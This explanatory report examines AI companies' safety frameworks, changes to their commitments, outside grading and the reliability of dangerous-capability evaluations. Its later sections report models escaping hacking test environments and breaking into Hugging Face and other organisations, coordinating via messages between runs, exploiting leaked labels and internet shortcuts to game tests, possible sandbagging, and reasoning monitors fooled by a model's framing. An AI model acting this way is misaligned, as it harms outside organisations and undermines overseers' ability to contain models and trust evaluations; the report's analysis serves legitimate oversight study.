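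OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models. It treats publishing a model's weights as a new deployment that may need its own assessment, even if it already offers the model as a service. Under its framework, testers should retrain the model as an attacker could. The framework does not forbid publishing the weights of a High model, but OpenAI would have to show that the risk was sufficiently minimised even without most of the protections it used for Astra.

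Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so each capable open model that a competitor releases could make Meta's next release easier to justify. Other publishers of open weights, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have promised less and had no full safety framework as of July 2026.

An open release can also affect companies that keep their weights private, because OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's less protected model. The competitor cannot undo the release if it has published the weights, though it might add protection later if it only sells access.

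## How binding are the promises, and have companies kept them?

A safety framework binds a company only until the company changes it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs voluntarily, and all three have since rewritten them. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of what they promise in it.

A company can therefore fail the public by breaking a promise that is still in force or by removing the promise before it has to act on it. Most of the known breaches are small, though some at OpenAI were more serious. The biggest change was an amendment in February 2026, in which Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

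### How a company changes its framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect, but version 3.0 allows publication on the day it takes effect.

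Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes increased oversight, such as the Trust's new power over the choice of outside reviewers, and others reduced it. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It said the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. The same update requires it to tell the public whenever it has removed something from a report.

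Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders its security measures had to stop. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but because the change came so close to the release, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat or was running out of time to meet the old standard.

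When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed the lowest two of its four risk levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that those levels no longer triggered anything, but thought they had helped people compare models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently reducing risk, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found them too vague to be much of a commitment.

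### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a model needed level 3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could first use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

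These steps mattered less by 2026 because Anthropic had activated its level 3 protections in May 2025. The general promise mattered more for level 4, whose safeguards Anthropic had not yet defined. It had promised to define them before training or deploying a model that needed them.

Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower commitments. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as level 3 for weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now recommends the more demanding measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them alone. It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

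| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short of what a model needs | Temporary measures, or else withdrawal, deletion of the weights or a pause in training | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Same as above | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
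| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Same as above | Delay until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |

"Highly capable" here means able to greatly accelerate AI research, so neither promise to delay covers misuse as such. Suppose a model could help a skilled team create a new biological weapon but could not do much to speed up AI research. Anthropic would extend its level 3 protections to more kinds of request and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such attacks, but it would not have to delay the model.

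In the current version of its policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply with the policy.

### Risk reports and the roadmap

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more about its risks and plans. Its risk reports cover the released models and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. Anthropic must also disclose where its practice has departed from the previous report. If it relies on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

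Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, most with dates. The company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to launch research projects on unusually strong forms of security. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic also aimed to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty.

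In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps user data could improve its safeguards. These goals were fairly easy to meet, since a project can launch and still fail, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. The automated attack system is stronger evidence of progress. It has already outperformed Anthropic's bug bounties, which suggests that the company was close to a goal it had set for January 2027.

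Anthropic may also revise the roadmap, but it says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it has missed them.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all AI developers. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

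Its second argument is that the thresholds had not worked as intended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it clear evidence to show governments and competitors. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking everyone else to do the same.

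Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers the top level of its own security scale "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. He argued that the company had a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding would have forced very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led to any unreasonable decisions.

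This is a strong argument, and it poses a problem for every safety framework. When a dangerous result has burdensome consequences for the company, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find the model safe. Anthropic removed some of that pressure by reducing those consequences, but this also removed much of what the result was supposed to achieve. It could have kept the consequences and let an outside organisation judge the results, but it doubted that suitable organisations existed yet.

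### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but were giving their own views. Their first reaction was negative, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought the promise had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protection. They also thought an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not.

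Williams and Freund became more positive after examining the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception for reckless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

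They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the roadmap, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also criticised its political efforts, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

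Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the old safety levels had forced Anthropic either to do something expensive or to admit that it had not. Now, he argued, the company only has to make a case for safety that it judges to be strong. He also pointed out that the promises about competitors do not cover what he considers the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards.

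Mowshowitz also complained that version 3.0 has no check before release: "You can just release things." This is somewhat overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant releases, and Anthropic must publish an updated analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. But no stated test result requires the officer to refuse approval.

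In Anthropic's defense, it never promised an unconditional pause. The 2023 policy allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and from 2024 Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. The policy always allowed amendments, too. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic still let people believe the commitment was firmer, and Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

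Anthropic followed its own procedure, so it did not breach the policy. It did not use the policy's exception, which required a reckless competitor, and Anthropic said there was none. It withdrew its promise to pause because it expected that keeping the promise would require too great a sacrifice, but such a promise is only useful when pausing requires sacrifice. People who had relied on the promise have good reason to feel misled, even if they agree that pausing alone would have achieved little.

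### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's April 2025 clause about competitors is narrower in some ways than the one Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI cannot relax its safeguards until a less careful developer has released a High or Critical model, whereas Anthropic could do so if a competitor was on track to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic set no such minimum, but promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

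*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is generally very critical of the company but approves of the clause, because a formal way to lower its safeguards might make OpenAI more willing to admit that they are inadequate. The article doubts that OpenAI will stay more protective than its competitor, but considers a public promise to do so better than nothing.

The minimum offers less protection than it appears to. If the worst developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more careful than that developer. It is therefore more important that relaxing the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI would judge that itself. The judgement would be especially hard if the other developer's model were open, because OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would still run that model themselves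 if OpenAI's more convenient service became less strict.

Conditions of this kind have become common. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support slowing or pausing the most advanced work, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

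### OpenAI's promised revision and the Preparedness team

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was revising its framework. Most of the document dated from December 2023, and the company considered it a poor fit for the systems it was now building, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had just concluded that Astra might be Critical, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

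That second model had not been under the new kind of monitoring because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that ties protection to measured capability has this weakness, since a measurement that is too low won't trigger the protection. OpenAI responded by requiring the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, whether or not anyone considers the model dangerous.

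OpenAI then released Astra under the April 2025 framework. By November it had introduced safety documentation and extra reviews that substantially changed how the company works. But these deal mainly with containing models inside the company, and they do not include the detailed safeguards against misuse that the framework had left unspecified for the Critical level.

OpenAI also had to answer a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. This reportedly happened at the end of July, about a week before OpenAI raised the alarm over Astra. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly called the change streamlining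 ahead of a stock market listing.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing Constantin's article.

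In both accounts, different people lead the different areas, so the dispute is partly about whether that still counts as a team. Constantin worried that nobody would have the whole picture, but Jain's position and the Safety Advisory Group both offer a way to bring the results together. OpenAI published extensive tests of Astra five weeks later, so the testing itself is unlikely to have collapsed. This does not show whether the people responsible for the tests had more or less influence than before.

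### Promises missed and promises kept

Anthropic has published the most detailed list of lapses. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show whether a model was as far below the danger level as the policy required. Anthropic had also changed its tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.

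Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had allowed better elicitation, and that it had no method for confidently predicting the safety margin. It then extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Both changes may well have produced better tests, but they also loosened requirements that Anthropic had failed to meet.

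Weak elicitation was probably the most serious of these lapses. Unlike finishing a test three days late, failing to draw out what a model can do may make the result wrong.

In a later and much longer gap, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for almost a year from May 2025. Whether this broke the policy depends on whether Anthropic classified the contractors as sufficiently trusted users, for whom the policy required only access controls and monitoring. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report, which suggests that the new reports can reveal failures that outsiders would not have found.

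OpenAI's most serious known lapses concern promises in its first framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, says the company ignored its promises to have its results independently audited and to test models specially trained for misuse. The 2025 version of the framework calls for outside testing only when OpenAI considers it warranted, which the commentary describes as weaker but more honest. The commentary also accuses OpenAI of rushing tests to avoid delaying releases.

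Meeting a deadline set by the release date isn't always enough. OpenAI published Astra's system card on release day, but staff may use a model widely before then, when someone could already steal it or an employee could misuse it. In its survey response to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI indicated that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

By METR's count, eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

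Companies have also kept some of their most important promises. Anthropic and OpenAI activated stronger protections for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof of danger, and Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 as promised. Anthropic also says its policy led it to develop better classifiers against weapons misuse. In each case, though, the company could meet the requirement and still release the product.

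### How outsiders score the companies

The AI Safety Index is one of the broadest regular attempts to grade this behaviour. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including tests of dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and military use. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

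Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They decided how much each indicator should count, and judged the companies against an absolute standard instead of ranking them. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get the overall score. The table includes the two areas most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

| Company | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
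|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The Institute's written summary gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C, which appears to be correct because a C+ starts at 2.3. Such a small difference should not carry much weight, because each grade is an average of a few people's opinions.

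Anthropic received the best grade for its framework even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. It also asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to say clearly who can stop a release.

The Index relies mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company may therefore get a low grade despite doing good work in private, or a high grade because it describes its work well. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face incident and Astra, so the grades do not reflect how OpenAI handled either.

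The Index measures how good a company's practices are, and only occasionally whether they match what the company promised. Its grades don't visibly distinguish between breaking a promise and never making one. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba Cloud did not, but neither has a full framework and both got a D- in that area. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both got an F.

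SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the Index uses for safety frameworks, also ranks the frameworks themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims examine what companies do to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's policy provides for something closer to a compliance audit. About once a year, a third party would review whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

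A score based only on kept promises would favour companies that promise very little. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism of version 3.0 by never offering to pause. A fair assessment also has to consider how demanding each promise was, and should count a weakened promise as a loss even when the company followed the rules for changing it.

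## Do the published tests support the companies' conclusions?

Published test results usually support a company's decision to add safeguards better than its decision that a model doesn't need more. A model that hasn't seen the answers rarely gets a high score by accident. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to get the model to show it. An honest company can make mistakes that raise or lower a result, and outsiders often can't tell from a system card which happened.

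### The 2025 analysis of evaluation reports

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) compared OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's conclusions about their models with the evidence they published. Stein-Perlman found that the companies mostly did not explain why their biology and cyber test scores meant that a model was safe, or say what results would have changed their conclusions.

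The table gives the main examples, as AI Lab Watch described them.

| Model and subject | Company's conclusion | Published evidence | What the company did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Close to the High threshold but below it | Did well on one test, and matched or beat experts on three others | Why these scores did not amount to High |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, cyber | No dangerous capability | 70% on professional-level hacking puzzles | What score would be dangerous |
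| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Did not consistently get users past the key bottlenecks | Six multiple-choice tests and a mention of red teaming | How human experts score, and what score would matter |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below the threshold for stronger protection | Many scores, some with thresholds | What the thresholds meant and which tests decided the matter |
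| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cyber | Dangerous capability ruled out | "Generally higher performance" than its predecessor on three simulated networks | The actual results |

A company's conclusion can be right even if the company doesn't explain it. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of High in biology, and it treated ChatGPT agent as High less than six weeks after the analysis appeared. The criticism is strongest for o3, whose scores seemed to contradict OpenAI's conclusion. It is weakest for Google DeepMind's cyber tests, where Stein-Perlman accepted that the low scores fitted the conclusion, even though the company had not stated its thresholds.

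Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation, but the evidence for this was less systematic. He called the examples cherry-picked because companies published too little about their methods for a full comparison.

### What companies explain better in 2026

OpenAI answered much of this criticism for its biology tests when it released Astra. It gave an indicative threshold for every current test, described where each threshold came from, and showed how much refusals affected the scores. It also named the tests that might be saturated and published the flaws in two it was retiring. Google DeepMind now publishes a separate report on how a model compares with the company's framework, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

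Outsiders have also begun to check reports against common criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied one set of criteria, STREAM, to three reports from spring 2025. The paper argues for publishing results because third parties can then examine the methods as well as the conclusions.

It is hard to predict a company's decision from its test scores. OpenAI treated Astra as High after it passed three of four tests, but did not say whether two would have been enough. Similarly, Anthropic never specified what result would have put Mythos 5.1 or 5.2 over the threshold for novel weapons.

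Companies also disclose little about elicitation. OpenAI reports that it tried a variety of methods on Astra, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Readers can't tell from this description how much effort went into each test or how much that effort raised the scores.

Published figures can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the tests. The mistake did not involve weapons or hacking, but the checks before release had failed to catch it.

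### Errors that make a model look weaker than it is

Weak elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. Stein-Perlman's Meta example comes from Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, who reran part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark with better scaffolding. On tests involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, which is the increase from 5% to 100% cited in the 2025 analysis. On a more advanced set of tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

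Meta used its tests to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities. AI Lab Watch agrees that the model was not dangerous, but considers Meta's reasoning "totally wrong", because tests this weak could have missed dangerous capabilities. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could have a meaningful impact. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been correct, but the model's low scores were not a good reason to believe it.

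A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Repeated attempts can produce an increase of that size without any change in the model. A model that solves a task on 15% of its attempts would have a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries. Whether the single-attempt or eight-attempt score is more informative depends on how easily the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run eight versions of an attack on a private copy of the software and keep the one that works. Someone following eight different laboratory plans might need months and a lot of material to find out which was right, so the single-attempt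 score is often more informative for biology.

Different testers can also get very different results from the same model. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but it didn't explain why.

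Broken tasks also lower scores. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the version of ExploitGym that the company was using. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 were, a model that solved every other task would score only 78%, too low to trigger a warning threshold of 80%. OpenAI has since replaced a test of AI research partly because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

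OpenAI also says that it would probably not reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed.

### Errors that make a model look stronger than it is

Overstated scores can lead a company to add safeguards that a model doesn't need. They can also make the company too relaxed later, because staff who know that a test overstates a model's abilities have a reason to dismiss the next high score, even if that score is accurate.

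Inflated test scores are usually caused by contamination, which means the model has already seen the answers, or something close to them, in its training data. Contamination probably inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but the company's conclusion held because Astra also did very well on flaws too recent to be in its training data.

A test environment can also reveal the answers, as happened with a protein-binding test that OpenAI had used to look for signs of Critical capability in biology. For each problem, the model received five similar protein designs aimed at the same spot on a target protein and had to predict which would bind to it. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one did. The unpublished data covered 43 target proteins, and the company had chosen the designs so that simple statistical shortcuts would not work.

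Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had used a label in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true", to work out how many designs would bind. OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason.

Suppose the model gets credit only for picking the right design and no others. Guessing yes or no for each of the five designs would be right about 3% of the time, but picking one at random, given that exactly one is correct, would be right 20% of the time. The leaked label alone could therefore have given a model with no knowledge of biology two-thirds of the 30% score set as the indicative threshold.

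Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The leak therefore did not cause a false alarm. But blind guessing would score above zero under that scoring rule, so something other than a lack of biological skill may have lowered Astra's score. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop.

OpenAI retired a second biology test because of its scoring method. The model had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly, and other AI models scored the designs by predicting how well each would work. Nobody made the sequences in a laboratory. A stronger model might therefore improve its score by learning to reproduce the scoring models' mistakes. OpenAI's newer tests compare predictions with laboratory measurements.

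Scoring can also go wrong in cyber tests. ExploitGym is supposed to give credit only if a model finds a hidden code by exploiting the intended flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal version checked only whether the code was correct. Models that had got onto the internet during the test could work out the code from published material, and most of them did. Any score that included those runs would have counted cheating as hacking skill. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version that runs offline and checks how the model found the code.

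### Saturated tests, thresholds and proxies

A saturated test shouldn't reassure anyone, but companies can be inconsistent about this. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, saturated and said it could no longer rule out danger. AI Lab Watch found that in its next report, on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said the models were below the threshold on the same test and did not mention the earlier warning.

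A threshold can be too high or too low, and outsiders can dispute it more easily if the company explains why it chose it. For the retired DNA test, OpenAI required a model to beat a free design program called Ledidi 90% of the time. It reasoned that because Ledidi was simple and widely available, only a very high win rate would indicate a real change in what people could do. OpenAI gave much less justification for the 30% threshold for protein binding. It attributed the figure to a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists, without saying why 30% would be more worrying than 25%.

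Even an accurate score on a sensible test may not reflect real harm, because the test is only a proxy. SecureBio tested whether models could get around the checks that DNA suppliers make, and Astra's answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then raised doubts about how efficient and reliable the approach would be, so it may not work in practice. The score therefore probably made the danger look greater than it was.

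Proxy tests can also give conflicting results. Astra got the highest score SecureBio has recorded on virology troubleshooting, but on another biology test it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. A company that had run only the second test would have concluded that Astra was less capable than Sol.

The disagreement was greater for hacking. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven most difficult. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system.

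The two results can both be right, because the testers may have meant different things by "hardened" and OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with up to 64 copies of itself. The Critical threshold depends on attacks against hardened targets, so if OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it could have made a reasonable case for keeping Astra at High. Instead, it took the more worrying evidence seriously, which is safer when tests conflict and a false negative could be catastrophic.

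### When models left the test environment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models taking hacking tests had broken into real companies' systems. These incidents are evidence of how much the two companies had missed about their own tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during testing with ExploitGym, an internal research model, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Its automated monitors already read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but they did not cover these tests.

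OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to a service inside the research environment. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted cyber tests two days later, and by 8 July models were back on the internet.

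The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI began to suspect its own models only after a separate alert on 19 July. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and told the public a day later.

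OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, and later published a detailed technical report. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

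The incident also showed a limit of ExploitGym, which scores each attempt separately. The models had found a way to leave messages for one another and share discoveries between runs. OpenAI thinks this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. A company that tests models one at a time could therefore underestimate what a group of them can do.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. Neither company had noticed, and Anthropic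 acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It had identified the three cases by the next day and published them on 30 July. The organisations it had managed to reach by then had not detected the intrusions on their own.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident that the first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. After finding this incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, covering far more than its cyber tests, and found nothing else of similar severity.

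In at least two of the four cases, the model turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the fictional target. Those runs would presumably have counted as failures because the model never found the planted answer, even though it had shown it could break into a real company. A table of scores would have misled readers about both the model's ability and the state of the test.

Outside testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

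Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. In September, after a more thorough analysis, it said it had relied too heavily on those statements. It concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

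Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits, and has now added one. It also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as a simulation.

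## Why does it matter that companies grade their own models?

A company that tests its own model has an interest in finding that it can release the model. Even when everyone involved is honest, outsiders have to guess how much that interest affected the result. A company's finding that its model is below a threshold is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from a neutral tester, while a finding that the model is over the threshold is usually stronger evidence.

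### How the conflict of interest works

Companies have a lot of money at stake when they grade their own models. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it had about $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Most of the difference has to come from customers or investors, and both expect competitive new models.

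The company that needs to release a model also chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out dangerous capabilities, and sets the score that counts as a warning. It keeps the transcripts, decides what to publish, and can change its rules if they become inconvenient. Other industries let companies do some of these things, but seldom all of them. Drug companies, for example, run trials of their own products, but they don't get the final say on whether the results are good enough, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

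Freedman and Hadfield are most concerned about disclosure. They argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is a fair description of Anthropic's first three cases, but it is not quite true of the break-in at Hugging Face, which the victim announced first.

A company can underestimate its model's dangerous capabilities even if nobody lies and each decision is reasonable. Suppose a team expects its model to be below a threshold, and one test gives an alarmingly high score. The team looks for a fault in the test, finds one, fixes it and runs the test again. When a fault in another test produces a low score, nobody looks for it. Since tests err in both directions, the team will correct more of the errors that make the model look dangerous than of those that make it look safe.

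*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways this can happen. People in a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. Safety staff may also come under pressure to test less, or to approve a model early to meet its launch date.

Companies that grade their own models have a conflict of interest, which is a reason to give their reassuring conclusions less weight, but not to ignore them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", which is too strong for catastrophic misuse. The paper is largely about harm to users at different stages of life, and its figures on poor monitoring cover organisations in general, not the few developers that run dangerous capability tests. Those developers have sometimes reached conclusions that cost them money, as OpenAI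 did when it classified Astra as Critical.

### What a company's conclusion is worth

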